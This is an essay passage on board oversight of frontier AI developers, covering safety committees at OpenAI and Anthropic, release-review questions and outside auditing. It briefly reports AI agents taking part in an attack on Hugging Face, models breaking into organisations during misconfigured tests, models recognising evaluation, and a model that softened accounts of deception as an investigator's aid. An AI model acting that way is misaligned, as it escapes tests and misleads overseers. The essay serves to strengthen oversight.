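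The two results conflict less than they seem to. Erkens and his colleagues found that companies with more independent boards raised more share capital during the crisis. Selling new shares at a low price hurts existing shareholders but makes the company safer for its lenders. Some of these boards may therefore have done what the public would have wanted, but they scored poorly because the study measured success by share returns. Share returns would be just as poor a measure for an AI developer's board, because delaying a dangerous model costs shareholders money and mostly benefits other people.

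Neither study shows that changing a board's structure would change the outcome. A cautious bank may both pay its risk officer well and avoid risky loans, without the first causing the second. Ellul and Yerramilli partly addressed this by comparing each bank with itself over time, but a new and more careful chief executive could still change both pay and lending at once. The 296 companies also went through the same crisis, so they provide less evidence than 296 independent cases would. Both studies counted visible features, such as meetings and job titles, which are weak evidence of whether anyone changed a decision.

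The studies offer modest support for an AI developer having a senior, well-paid risk officer and an experienced committee that meets often, but much less for simply adding independent directors.

### Why OpenAI's board could not make its decision stick

OpenAI's directors had more legal authority than most boards when they dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023. Employees and investors revolted, and four days later he was back and most of the directors who had removed him were leaving (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *As Anthropic Goes Public*). An independent review later pointed to a breakdown in trust.

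The board seems to have lacked information long before the dismissal. Helen Toner, one of the directors who voted for it, said in 2024 that the board had learned of ChatGPT's launch from Twitter. Directors cannot challenge a release they don't know is coming. The board also had little support among the staff, many of whom had money at stake in the company.

Dismissing a chief executive is also a clumsy way to control a model. It threatens everyone's job and savings, so a board will rarely do it and may fail when it tries. Delaying one model by three weeks is a much smaller step, and employees are unlikely to resign over it. A committee with this narrower power can use it several times a year, so that both the committee and management get used to it.

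### The Safety and Security Committee

OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee has this narrower power. When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, the attorneys general of California and Delaware obtained 20 concessions, according to Not For Private Gain. The committee belongs to the board of the non-profit OpenAI Foundation but oversees safety and security at the company, where it can require safeguards and halt releases. On safety and security matters, the company's directors must consider only OpenAI's mission, not shareholders' financial interests.

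Zico Kolter, who heads the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University, chairs the committee. He sits on the non-profit's board. He is not on the company's board, but he may attend its meetings and see the information it receives on AI safety. Kolter said the agreements largely confirmed powers the committee already had, but he would not say whether it had ever used them (O'Brien, 2025, *The professor leading OpenAI's safety panel*).

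He was more forthcoming in May 2026, when he testified in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. He said the committee had twice "sort of formally requested a delay of models", and that on many other occasions its requests for information or more data before a final review had also delayed a model. He said nobody had pushed back when the committee used its authority.

This is some of the best public evidence that directors at an AI developer have challenged management, and under the definition above, the informal requests count as much as the formal ones. But the evidence lacks detail, and a two-month delay to repair a broken safeguard would be very different from a three-day wait for a missing table. The lack of pushback could mean that executives respect the committee, or that it has rarely asked for anything they minded giving.

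Kolter testified before OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, the committee's hardest known case. The agreements give the committee a right of approval, so it must have either cleared Astra or chosen not to stop it. The committee may have had at least sixteen days to examine the model, because OpenAI disclosed its preliminary evidence that long before the release. The two days between the Critical designation and the release would have been far too short for part-time directors to do so.

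A committee can question a release very well and still let it go ahead. To show that this happened with Astra, OpenAI would need to disclose when the directors first saw the test results, what they asked for and what changed as a result. Not For Private Gain requested much the same information about the committee's work in general.

### Overlapping boards and missing staff

In September, Not For Private Gain objected mainly that the non-profit's board and the company's board had almost the same members. Kolter was the only director who sat on the non-profit's board but not the company's. OpenAI had recently added David Vélez and Robin Vince to both boards. Each runs a company that is a large enough OpenAI customer to appear on its website.

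Overlap has some advantages. A director who sits on both boards knows the company's plans early and doesn't depend on an observer's notes. Because company directors must ignore profit on safety matters, the legal duties of the two jobs also shouldn't conflict. But OpenAI has not explained publicly what counts as a safety and security matter. A decision to use less computing power for monitoring could be a safety decision or a budget decision, and directors who have already approved the budget may prefer to call it a budget decision.

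Serving only the non-profit doesn't remove the financial interest either. Not For Private Gain puts the non-profit's stake in the company at close to $200 billion, so even a director with no shares oversees a charity that becomes poorer if a delay lowers the company's value. But that director gains nothing personally and has a duty to the mission, which is about as much independence as this structure allows.

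The shortage of staff is easier to fix. In November 2025, Nathan Calvin of Encode, a policy non-profit that has clashed with OpenAI, told O'Brien that he was "cautiously optimistic", particularly if Kolter's committee could hire people. Ten months later, Calvin signed a report by Not For Private Gain, which found no public evidence that OpenAI's non-profit had any staff to help it oversee the company. OpenAI's non-profit had hired people to give away money but still had no chief executive.

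Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, came closest to replying. Asked at the Musk trial whether the non-profit had its own safety researchers, he indicated that it did not, and said the company was the part of OpenAI that "does AI research and ensures safety". It makes sense to keep the research in the company, where the models are. But a committee that checks the research needs staff too, and the company has already promised to give the non-profit personnel and resources free of charge.

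OpenAI has since made one real improvement. The OpenAI Foundation appointed Paul Christiano to its board and to the Safety and Security Committee, and made him a non-voting observer on the company's board. This appears to satisfy the agreements' condition that a second director serve only the non-profit. Christiano led alignment research at OpenAI until 2021, founded the Alignment Research Center and has evaluated frontier models for the US government, so few people are better qualified to judge whether a test result supports a claim.

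His appointment adds less to the committee's independence. In November 2025, three of the committee's four members also sat on the company's board. If nothing else has changed, the committee now has five members, and those three can still outvote Kolter and Christiano. Christiano also keeps his government job, where he will recuse himself from OpenAI matters and from all model evaluations. The recusal addresses an obvious conflict, but the government loses an expert evaluator. The Foundation's announcement doesn't mention any staff for the committee.

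### Anthropic's board, trust and founders

Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 26 October, describes how the company divides the power to block decisions among its directors, a trust and its founders. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company, generally elects and can remove a majority of the directors. The seven co-founders control one special share with 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters, including the election of the remaining directors.

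The founders hold that share through Founder LLC. Each continuing founder has one vote in the company, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*, so any four of the seven can direct all 50.1%. Ordinary investors hold the other 49.9%.

This protected Anthropic from its new shareholders before they bought any shares. Anthropic (2026) priced its shares at $83 on 18 November, the day its registration took effect, and was selling 956 million of them, worth about $79 billion. Buyers angry about a delayed model cannot vote the directors out, but they can sell, and a falling share price hurts employees and founders who own stock. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*, expected the share sale to put increasing pressure on the whole structure.

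The board's safety and risk committee has two members, according to a Reuters report carried by KSL. Vas Narasimhan runs the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell is a former Trump White House official. Narasimhan comes from an industry that has to prove its products are safe before selling them, which prepares him well to read a release paper. But he also has a large company to run, and neither man is an AI specialist. If either of them is ill or has a conflict of interest, the committee is left with one member.

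Such a small committee depends heavily on its charter, which sets out its powers. Shareholders should check that the charter gives the committee the right to hold back a release until the full board has voted, direct access to test results, and a budget for its own experts. If the committee's only job is to "review" and "discuss" safety, executives would still decide whether to release.

If the committee objects to a release and the chief executive disagrees, the full board can settle the dispute, so the number of directors on each side matters. When Narasimhan joined, Anthropic announced that directors appointed by the trust now made up a majority. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, reports that one of the trust's four seats was vacant by 7 October. That left three directors chosen by the trust and three chosen by shareholders. The rules at the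 time let the chief executive, Dario Amodei, break a tie, so he could have decided an evenly split vote on a release he had proposed.

The post's author expected Anthropic to amend its certificate of incorporation again before the share sale, so the rule may have changed. Either way, the trust could restore its majority by filling the seat. It should fill any vacancy quickly, and a chief executive shouldn't have a casting vote on whether to release a model.

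The trust itself is too slow to stop a release. It acts by electing and removing directors and, according to NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?*, has no direct power to dismiss the chief executive. CNA's *Anthropic adds former Harvard science dean to oversight body* reports that it also advises the company's leaders on major decisions about AI risks. Its chair, Neil "Buddy" Shah, works in global health, and the trustees include the former Federal Reserve chair Ben Bernanke, the national security expert Richard Fontaine and the physicist Christopher Stubbs.

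In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thezvi considers this a good governance body but not an AI safety body. The criticism is fair on expertise, but outsiders may notice assumptions that AI researchers share, which is why Tallarita wanted directors with some distance from the field.

thezvi also reads the filing as letting the founders overrule the trust if the employees, who have a special class of voting shares, side with them. If so, the trust's independence lasts only as long as the founders and staff tolerate it. Anthropic's defence is that its founders are "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission", and they did leave OpenAI in 2020 and have sometimes taken a different line from other developers on safety. They may well be more willing to delay a model than ordinary shareholders would be. But two of the seven are the chief executive and the president, so the system ultimately relies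 on people whose decisions the committee is supposed to challenge.

### Google, Meta, Microsoft and SpaceX

The other large developers give their directors less specific powers. In their recent proxy statements, Google's parent Alphabet assigns the main oversight of risk to its Audit and Compliance Committee, while Microsoft assigns responsible AI to a committee on environmental, social and public policy. Meta uses its Privacy and Product Compliance Committee. These committees also handle privacy law, accounts or carbon emissions, and a duty to oversee AI doesn't give them the right to hold back a model. The safety framework of xAI, now part of SpaceX, did not mention a board committee when Stelling and colleagues scored it.

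The committees also differ in how safely their members could block a release. Mark Zuckerberg has a majority of the votes at Meta, and in 2025 Larry Page and Sergey Brin together had slightly more than half of Alphabet's. The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’* observes that SpaceX's share sale concentrated power in Elon Musk, whereas Anthropic's plan spreads it among seven founders. A director who blocks a model that a controlling shareholder wants may soon lose their seat. Microsoft has no controlling shareholder, so its directors have less to fear from any one person, but it did not sign the White House Accord and has not made the accord's promise of an independent committee.

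### Audit committee or separate committee

A developer's board could assign catastrophic and misuse risks to its audit committee or to a separate safety committee. The audit committee has the advantage that it already meets regularly and receives the internal auditors' reports. Stock exchanges also require its members to be independent, and no exchange has a similar rule for safety committees.

Because Anthropic's trust elects most of the board, Nasdaq treats the company as a "controlled company" and exempts it from some committee rules. KSL reported that Anthropic is using the exemption to put its president, Daniela Amodei, on the committee that nominates directors. The exemption does not cover the audit committee, which must consist entirely of independent directors after a transition period of up to a year. An executive could therefore join a safety committee more easily than an audit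 committee, unless the safety committee's charter forbids it.

The main argument against using the audit committee is that it has too little time. Suppose it meets eight times a year for three hours, or 24 hours a year. The accounts, the outside auditor, legal compliance and cybersecurity could easily take 20 of them. If the developer releases three major models a year, the committee has 80 minutes for each, with nothing left for incidents, trend reports or changes to the safety framework. It could meet more often, but directors chosen for their knowledge of accounting would then spend much of their time on something else.

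Audit committees also tend to judge harm by its effect on the company, as Boeing's did. The board can give a separate committee a charter that puts harm to outsiders first, and can choose its members for that purpose. Niemann found that companies describe the work of such committees more fully, but this is only weak support for having one, since companies that take AI seriously may be more likely both to set one up and to write about it.

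Separating the safety committee from the audit committee creates problems too. The safety committee may not hear that internal auditors found a control failure, and the audit committee may approve a prospectus that describes safeguards the safety committee knows are weak. The rest of the board may also stop paying attention to safety because a committee is now responsible for it.

A frontier developer should have a safety committee separate from its audit committee, because the work is too large and too different to add to the audit committee's agenda. The audit committee should continue to oversee the internal auditors and what the company tells investors. The safety committee should decide on releases and be able to order an audit of any safeguard. One director should serve on both, and the head of internal audit should send findings about safeguards to both at the same time. On a small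 board, the same few people may have to do all of this. If so, adding directors is better than merging the committees.

### A release paper that calls the risk low

Cedar, a hypothetical developer, wants to release a model in ten days. Its safety committee gets a two-page paper with these claims:

- The model scored 58% on the company's hacking test, below the 60% threshold for stronger safeguards.
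- The filters blocked 99% of 2,000 dangerous requests.
- An outside firm tested the model for two weeks and found no reliable way past the filters.
- The safety team supports the release.
- The residual risk of catastrophic misuse is low.

Every claim is true, and a busy committee might approve the release in five minutes. A director should first ask how many tasks the hacking test has. It has 200, and the model completed 116 (58%), so four more would have taken it to the threshold. The margin of error is about 1.96 × √(0.58 × 0.42 / 200), or 7 percentage points, so the model's true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from 51% to 65%.

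The result therefore doesn't show that the model is below the threshold. Cedar would need about 2,300 similar tasks to reduce the margin of error to 2 points. It would be quicker to treat the threshold as crossed and install the stronger safeguards. The committee should delay approval until Cedar does one or the other.

The director should also ask whether the model recognised that it was being tested. Anthropic told investors in a draft of its prospectus that this possibility places "a significant limitation on our ability to assess model safety", according to Hindustan Times' *Selling shares, warning humanity of existential risk*. If Cedar's staff have not checked for this, they should check before the release.

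The next question is which requests got past the filters. A 99% success rate on 2,000 requests leaves 20 failures. Sixty of the requests concerned the control systems of power stations and waterworks, and 15 of the failures were among them. The filters therefore failed on 25% of requests about the subject most likely to lead to a catastrophe, and on about 0.3% of the rest. This should delay the release unless Cedar can completely switch off help with these control systems in the meantime.

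The remaining questions need no arithmetic:

| Question | An answer that supports approval | An answer that should delay it |
|---|---|---|
| What does "low" mean compared with the board's limit? | All the assessors' estimates are below the limit. | Nobody has made an estimate, or one assessor is above the limit and the committee has not heard why. |
| Which version did the outside firm test? | The one customers will get. | An earlier one, before the last round of training. |
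| Who on the safety team disagreed? | Two people, whose written reasons are attached. | "We reached a consensus", and nobody can say how. |
| What has changed since the last model? | Two new tools, which staff tested together with the model. | Customers will get a tool that was not part of the tests. |
| How quickly could Cedar withdraw the model? | Within an hour, as a drill last month showed. | Nobody has tried, or Cedar will publish the weights. |
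| Why does the launch have to be in ten days? | It doesn't. | A rival is about to launch, so there is no time for another test. |

Publishing the weights need not rule out a release, but the committee should require much stronger evidence first.

Executives will probably object that delay does harm too, and they are right. Customers may need the model to find flaws in their own software, and a less careful rival may win those customers. The committee should ask executives to quantify this harm, then weigh it against the risk of release. Sometimes the harm will justify a limited release to a few trusted customers while Cedar repairs the filter, but it doesn't justify calling the risk low when the evidence fails to support that rating.

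The committee should then make a decision that someone can check. In this case, it could withhold approval until the stronger safeguards are in place, the filter meets a stated standard on requests about control systems, and the outside firm has tested the final version. The minutes should name the executive responsible for each condition. The engineers can choose how to meet the conditions, and the committee's own staff or the internal auditors should confirm the results. If the chief executive wants to launch sooner, the full board should vote, with no casting vote for the chief executive, and the minutes should record how each director voted.

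## When outside oversight can be trusted

Cedar's safety committee wanted an outside firm to test the final version of the model. If the firm finds no way past the filters, the directors still have to decide how much to trust that result. The firm may be very good, or it may have held back because it has learned that developers don't rehire testers who find too much.

### Auditors, evaluators, peer reviewers and inspectors

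People use "audit" loosely for almost any check by an outsider. It helps to separate four kinds of outsider by who controls them.

| Type | Who appoints them | Who pays | What they usually see | Who gets the report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Auditor, who compares a company's claims and practices with a standard | The company, ideally through a board committee | The company | Records, controls and staff | Directors, with a short public opinion in some fields |
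| Evaluator, who tests a model or its safeguards | The developer, by invitation | The developer, or the evaluator's own donors | The model, sometimes with its safeguards off | The developer, and sometimes the public |
| Peer reviewer, who does similar work at another company | An industry body | The industry body's members | Daily operations on site | The company's executives and the industry body |
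| Public inspector | A government | Taxpayers, or a levy on the industry | Whatever the law entitles them to see | An agency that can impose penalties |

Some organisations don't fit into one row. The UK AI Security Institute resembles an inspector because it is part of the government and doesn't depend on developers for income. But it tests models by agreement with their developers. It relied on Anthropic's cooperation to test Claude Opus 5's alignment and cyber skills, for example, and a developer that disliked its findings could decline the next test.

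### What a pass is worth

Suppose a committee thinks there is a 20% chance that a safeguard is unsound, meaning it would not stop a determined attacker. Of 100 such safeguards, 20 are unsound and 80 are sound. A strict auditor passes 20% of the unsound ones and 90% of the sound ones. A lenient auditor passes 80% of the unsound ones and 98% of the sound ones.

| | Strict auditor | Lenient auditor |
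|---|---|---|
| Unsound safeguards that pass | 4 | 16 |
| Sound safeguards that pass | 72 | 78.4 |
| All safeguards that pass | 76 | 94.4 |
| Chance that a safeguard is unsound after a pass | 5% | 17% |

When the strict auditor passes a safeguard, the chance that it is unsound falls from 20% to about 5%. When the lenient auditor passes one, the chance falls only to about 17%, which is hardly worth the fee, though the two reports might look identical. A failure means about the same from either auditor, because roughly two-thirds of the safeguards that the strict auditor fails are unsound, and slightly more of those that the lenient one fails.

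Even an honest developer has a reason to prefer the lenient auditor. The strict one wrongly fails 8 of the 80 sound safeguards, and each mistake could delay a launch.

A strict auditor's pass is also weaker evidence if the developer shopped around for it. If the developer hires up to three strict auditors in turn and shows the board only the first pass, an unsound safeguard has a 49% chance of passing at least once (1 − 0.8^3), and the chance that a passed safeguard is unsound doubles to 11%. Directors should therefore ask for results from every firm the company hired.

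Two passes from strict auditors who work independently and use different tests would lower the chance to about 1%.

A committee rarely knows how many unsound safeguards its auditor would pass. Finding out requires comparing auditors' reports with the truth, as a group of economists did in India.

### The Gujarat experiment

In 1996 the High Court of Gujarat, a state in western India, ordered highly polluting factories to get a yearly environmental audit from an outside firm. The factories chose and paid their auditors. The rules looked strict. No firm could audit a plant for more than three years running, audit teams had to renew their certificates every two years, and the regulator could strike off a firm that filed false reports.

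Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) reported in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* that the system worked badly. Factories that disclosed what they paid for an audit spent about 24,000 rupees on average, but a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost about 40,000. Some auditors probably never took the samples.

With the Gujarat Pollution Control Board, the economists tested a different system on 473 plants in 2009 and 2010. They left 240 plants under the old rules and changed four things for the other 233:

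1. They assigned each plant an auditor at random.
2. They paid the auditors from a central pool, at a flat 45,000 rupees, which covered the work and left a modest profit.
3. Engineers from independent colleges made unannounced visits to repeat 20% of the readings, typically ten days after the audit.
4. In the second year, pay depended on how well an auditor's readings matched the engineers'. The more accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

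Late in the second year, the engineers also repeated readings at some of the plants under the old rules. The legal limit for particles in boiler smoke was 150 milligrams per cubic metre. The auditors at these plants reported that 93% of readings were within the limit, and that 73% were between three-quarters of the limit and the limit itself. The engineers found that 59% of readings were over the limit.

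Across all pollutants, auditors under the old rules falsely reported about 29% of readings as legal. The new rules reduced these false reports by about 80%.

These results allow a rough estimate of the share of violations that auditors passed. Under the old rules, 44% of the engineers' readings broke the limit and auditors falsely cleared 29% of all readings, so they passed about 65% of violations. The same calculation gives about 14% under the new rules. Both estimates could be somewhat too low because they assume that auditors never reported a legal reading as illegal. The gap between them is almost as wide as the gap between the lenient and strict auditors in the example.

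Some audit firms worked under both sets of rules at the same time, and they reported more violations at the plants with the new rules. The improvement therefore didn't depend on finding more honest auditors. This matters for a board that relies on its auditor's good reputation, because the same firm can be strict with one client and lenient with another.

Plants under the new rules also polluted less. About six months after the last audits, their average readings were 0.21 standard deviations lower than those at plants under the old rules, or about a fifth of the typical spread between readings. Most of the fall was in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. A few extremely dirty plants under the old rules account for part of the difference. When Duflo and colleagues capped the most extreme readings, the effect shrank to between 0.11 and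 0.14 standard deviations.

The dirtiest plants made most of the reductions in pollution, while the share of readings within the legal limit barely rose. This is probably because the regulator reserved its harshest penalties for plants far above the limit. It did impose such penalties, cutting off water or electricity to about 10% of the plants in the year before the study.

Because the four changes were made together, the experiment can't show how much each one contributed. Reported pollution jumped when auditors began to be paid for accuracy, which suggests that this change helped. The economists also argue that the changes depend on one another. An auditor who faces repeat checks but still relies on the factory for next year's contract has a reason to stay lenient, and one who is randomly assigned but paid too little can't afford to do the work.

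In January 2015 Gujarat adopted random assignment and fixed fees across the scheme. It had also approved repeat checks on site, but had still not introduced them in 2019, according to 3ie's *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India* (2019). These checks would reveal whether the other changes were working. 3ie, which supported the study, suggests that a lack of money and staff or the influence of existing auditors could explain the delay.

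### What could transfer to AI

Central payment would be easy to copy. Developers could pay into a fund run by a public agency or an independent body, which would set each fee before the audit began. Random assignment is harder because few firms are qualified, and a draw might pick one that recently advised the developer. The fund could instead exclude firms with conflicts and choose among the rest, which would still stop the developer from choosing its own auditor.

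Repeat checks would work for some of an auditor's claims but not others. If an auditor reports that a filter blocks 99% of a set of dangerous requests, a second team can send the same requests to the same version of the model, provided the developer has kept it. But a second team can't measure the true risk of catastrophe, so it can't check a report that the risk is low. Auditors should therefore be paid for accuracy only on claims that can be checked.

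A developer could also test its auditors with planted faults. Duflo and colleagues mention a theoretical scheme in which a supervisor secretly changes something and sees whether the monitor reports it. With the committee chair's permission, someone could switch off a filter on a test copy of a model, or remove a signature from a release file. If the auditors missed 6 of 30 planted faults, the committee could estimate that they pass about 20% of unsound controls, with a margin of error of about 14 percentage points. This rough estimate would still be very useful, though real faults may be harder to find than planted ones.

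The comparison with Gujarat is limited because auditors there knew how to measure smoke, though many chose not to. Better incentives can't help an AI auditor who has no reliable test to run.

### Peer review in the nuclear industry

American nuclear utilities set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) after the Three Mile Island accident of 1979. The American Nuclear Society's *Jeff Place on INPO's strategy for industry growth* (2026) describes INPO's mission as promoting excellence in safety and reliability. Teams that include staff from other utilities visit a plant, watch how people work and compare what they see with best practice elsewhere. Because these staff run similar plants, they can notice bad habits that an ordinary auditor would miss.

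On paper, INPO is not independent of the companies it reviews. Its members elect its board every year from among their own senior executives. NRC's *Convention on Nuclear Safety Report* described a board of twelve chief executives and two presidents of member utilities. (NRC is the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the federal regulator.)

Utilities have good reason to take INPO's reviews seriously. A serious accident at one plant could turn the public against all of them, so each utility has a stake in its neighbours' safety. The political scientist Joseph Rees called his 1994 book about INPO *Hostages of Each Other*. INPO also grades plants, and chief executives learn how their grades compare with their peers'. The industry's mutual insurer takes the grades into account, so a poor one can cost a utility money.

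INPO also works alongside a public regulator that can fine a utility or shut a plant. In 1991, Congress's auditor, GAO, examined whether the regulator relied too heavily on INPO. GAO found no evidence that the regulator, which had access to INPO's evaluations, used them in place of its own inspections. In some cases, though, the regulator had not issued a safety notice because INPO had already alerted the industry.

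The public sees much less. When someone requested INPO documents under the Freedom of Information Act, NRC (2019) asked INPO for its view. INPO replied that its reports were confidential commercial information, and NRC treated them that way. There is a good case for this secrecy, because a plant manager will speak more frankly to visitors if the conversation won't appear in a newspaper. But it also keeps the reports from people who live near the plants.

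It is hard to say how much safer INPO has made nuclear power. The American Nuclear Society interview gives the utilities most of the credit for forty years of improvement and describes INPO as one of several bodies that helped. Regulation and technology also changed over those years.

AI developers have a similar reason to watch one another, since a catastrophe with one company's model could lead governments to restrict everyone's. But AI developers compete for the same customers, which most American utilities did not do when they founded INPO. A reviewer from OpenAI who spent a week at Anthropic would see trade secrets valuable to her employer. AI developers also have no regulator with the NRC's powers to act when peer pressure fails.

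Peer review might still suit narrow subjects on which developers have little to lose by being open. For example, they could share reports of near misses in test environments and inspect one another's safeguards against models escaping. Peer review would be a poor way to decide whether a rival may release a model.

### METR and Redwood at OpenAI

After the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI let outsiders investigate how its agents had behaved. Two people from METR and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety research group, worked on OpenAI's premises for six days in total. METR took no fee but accepted about $400,000 worth of free use of OpenAI's models for the analysis.

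The investigators read message board entries and about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' raw reasoning, and they questioned nine OpenAI researchers in some depth. OpenAI had originally scheduled only two days, and for the first two visits it supplied about 285 transcripts that it had selected. When the investigators pointed out gaps, OpenAI invited them back and eventually gave them a far fuller set.

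They then checked whether this set was complete by drawing 100 messages at random and looking for the transcript that had produced each one. They concluded that the agents in their data were responsible for well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board. Any auditor could copy this method. A company that chooses which documents an auditor sees can mislead the auditor without falsifying any of them, and a random sample makes that much harder.

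According to The Decoder, METR said the day before it reached its agreement with OpenAI that a thorough investigation of this kind would require the ability to run every model involved, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data for similar incidents. At OpenAI, investigators could interview staff and read most of the transcripts, but they could not run the main model, which OpenAI had also barred its own researchers from using. Their scope did not include how the behaviour arose in training or whether OpenAI's safeguards and planned repairs were adequate.

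OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report apart from the broad scope and terms of the work. It limited the investigators to 30 quotations from the agents' reasoning, though their private report had contained over 100. METR responded by stating at the start of the report that, except where noted, the redactions had removed nothing important to its conclusions. Readers have to trust METR on this, but that is better than not knowing whether anything important is missing.

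METR also disclosed that its judgement calls during drafting and redaction were affected by a concern that a harsh report might discourage developers from inviting investigators in future, though it stood by its conclusions. Unlike Gujarat's auditors, who needed the next contract, METR took no fee, but it still relied on developers for future invitations. An evaluator that refuses payment is therefore not fully independent if the developer controls its access.

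Another weakness, unrelated to OpenAI's terms, was that the investigators relied on a model that had taken part in the attack. The transcripts were so long that the investigators delegated much of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, which accounted for about 5% of the agents involved. The model made errors and sometimes described deceptive behaviour too charitably. METR did not catch it lying but was not confident that it would have noticed a lie.

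The investigation is good evidence about what the agents did, but much weaker evidence about whether OpenAI is safe now. The agreement covered seven questions, and the investigators were not asked to assess OpenAI's current safety. Directors who receive an outside report should read its list of excluded questions before its findings.

### Embedded evaluators

In September 2026 Anthropic pledged to embed third-party evaluators in the company, and OpenAI promised to match it. An embedded evaluator works inside a developer for months instead of visiting after something goes wrong. OpenAI's staff first saw an agent using a message board in May, and an embedded evaluator might have asked about it then. METR reached its agreement with OpenAI about nine weeks later, on 29 July.

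Evaluators who spend months in a company may start to think like its staff, or hope to join them. The American nuclear regulator faces the same problem with the resident inspectors it stations at power plants, so it limits how long they may stay at one site. Those inspectors at least work for the government, whereas the aviation regulator relied on Boeing's own engineers to help certify the 737 MAX.

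The pledges will therefore mean little until the companies publish the terms. An embedded evaluator should be able to choose which records to read, attend the meetings where executives decide on a release, and call the chair of the safety committee without asking permission. The company should not be able to end the arrangement without the committee's consent. If the arrangement ends, the evaluator should be free to say so publicly and explain why.

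### When the outside test is faulty

Using an outside evaluator does not guarantee a good test. In 2026, some tests that developers ran with Irregular, an outside security firm, turned out to be misconfigured. Such mistakes can make a model look safer or more dangerous than it is. In a hacking test, they can also harm people outside the test, as Anthropic found when its models broke into three organisations during misconfigured evaluations.

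When an outside firm and a developer run a test together, each can easily assume that the other has checked the barriers. The contract should name one person who confirms before every run that the test environment is sealed, and a separate team should first try to get out of it. If something goes wrong, neither the firm nor the developer should investigate alone, because both have a reason to play down the mistake.

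### Graded levels of audit

A passed audit is easier to interpret if the auditor explains how much it took on trust. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels for this purpose. At the lower levels, auditors rely heavily on what the company gives them and can mainly judge one system. At the higher levels, they rely less on the company's word and examine the whole company, including its internal use of models and how it makes decisions. An auditor at the fourth level could rule out any deception by the company that would materially change the findings.

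They describe the first level as the best of current practice and recommend it as a minimum for frontier AI. The leading developers should aim for the second soon. Nobody can yet carry out an audit at the third or fourth level, so no auditor a developer hires today can rule out serious deception by that developer, even if the audit finds no problems.

Brundage and colleagues also want each audit finding to list its assumptions and expire automatically when one of them stops being true. A conclusion about a model can become misleading within days or weeks if the developer changes the model or the software around it. Between scheduled audits, auditors would return after a major release or incident and use automated monitoring for whatever changes daily.

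The proposal would protect auditors' independence by requiring them to disclose their financial ties and use standard contracts that make it harder for developers to shop for a favourable result. Anyone moving between a developer and an audit firm would have to wait before starting the new job. A non-profit body would set standards, subject to government approval, and could withdraw an auditor's accreditation. It would be modelled on the board that Congress created in the Sarbanes-Oxley Act to inspect the auditors of listed companies. The body could also check auditors' results by repeating some of their tests, as the college engineers did in Gujarat.

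Several of the paper's many contributors work for organisations that evaluate, certify or insure AI and could gain if developers bought more audits. This is a reason for some caution about how much auditing the paper recommends, but less of a reason to doubt its rules on independence, which would make auditors' work harder.

### The auditors that developers have promised to hire

The six companies that signed the White House Accord have until 31 December 2026 to hire an external auditor. The White House statement of 3 December, as CNA reported it, named no auditors, and none of the six appears to have announced one since. The terms of the contract will matter more than which firm they hire.

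The Accord leaves those terms to the companies, so a board can set better ones without waiting for a law. OpenAI's arrangement with METR is a useful starting point, although METR was investigating one incident rather than auditing the company.

| Condition | METR at OpenAI | What a board should require from its auditor |
|---|---|---|
| Appointment | OpenAI invited METR | The safety committee chooses, and sees a list of every firm that management approached |
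| Pay | No fee, but free use of OpenAI's models | A fixed fee, agreed in advance, and no other business with the developer |
| Access | Transcripts and interviews, but not the main model | The auditor picks the records and the staff, and can run the models in use |
| Skill | Experienced evaluators, who relied heavily on AI for the analysis | A named specialist for each safeguard, and someone to check the AI's work |
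| Repeat checks | A random check that the data was complete | A second team repeats a fifth of the tests without notice |
| Publication | A public report that OpenAI could redact | The full report to directors, and a public summary with the auditor's own note on redactions |
| Consequences | None agreed in advance | A failed safeguard holds up the release until the auditor has tested the repair |

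The first condition is weaker than Gujarat's, because a committee of the company's own directors still chooses the auditor. National Law Review similarly says of the Accord that an auditor the company hires and pays is obviously different from one a public body appoints. A group of developers could go further voluntarily by letting an outside body assign their auditors.

The hardest condition to meet without a government is that an auditor's findings have consequences. Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, whom Rugaber and colleagues quote, thinks that only legal liability, regulation and an end to the race between developers will reduce the risks. The Gujarat results partly support him, since the plants that cut pollution were mainly those with the most to fear from the regulator. But a board can create one consequence itself by refusing to approve a release because of an auditor's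 finding, even if no public body ever sees that finding.

### State legislation

State legislators in Illinois (SB 315) and California (SB 813 and AB 1405) have taken up the subject. The two California bills would address different parts of the problem.

SB 813, as introduced in 2025, would let the state's attorney general designate private bodies to certify developers. A certified developer could use its certificate as a defence if sued over harm from its model. Developers would therefore have a strong reason to seek certification from the most lenient certifier, and certifiers would compete for their fees. The attorney general could act against a careless certifier, but Gujarat's regulator had a similar power over auditors, and it did little good while nobody was repeating the auditors' readings.

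AB 1405, as introduced, would have auditors enrol with the state and give the public a way to report their misconduct. A public register would help a board spot an auditor with a bad record, but it wouldn't change who chooses or pays the auditor.

Compulsory audits can still be unreliable. When Gujarat's High Court required audits, factories bought the cheapest and most favourable ones they could find. A state law requiring audits of AI developers would do more good if it also took the choice of auditor away from the developer and paid for someone to repeat part of the work.

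### Secrecy, scarce skill and false comfort

Developers object that outsiders could leak or steal their secrets, and a stolen copy of a model could indeed do more harm than a missed audit. But Brundage and colleagues point out that companies already show sensitive material to financial auditors, possible buyers and security testers under strict contracts. Auditors can also read the most sensitive files on the developer's premises, as METR did, without removing any.

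The need for secrecy is a weaker reason to withhold the findings from the public. An attacker might benefit from knowing exactly how a filter fails, but not from knowing that it failed an audit and that the company has since repaired it. When a developer and its auditor disagree about a redaction, the safety committee should decide, because management may want to hide embarrassing findings as well as secrets.

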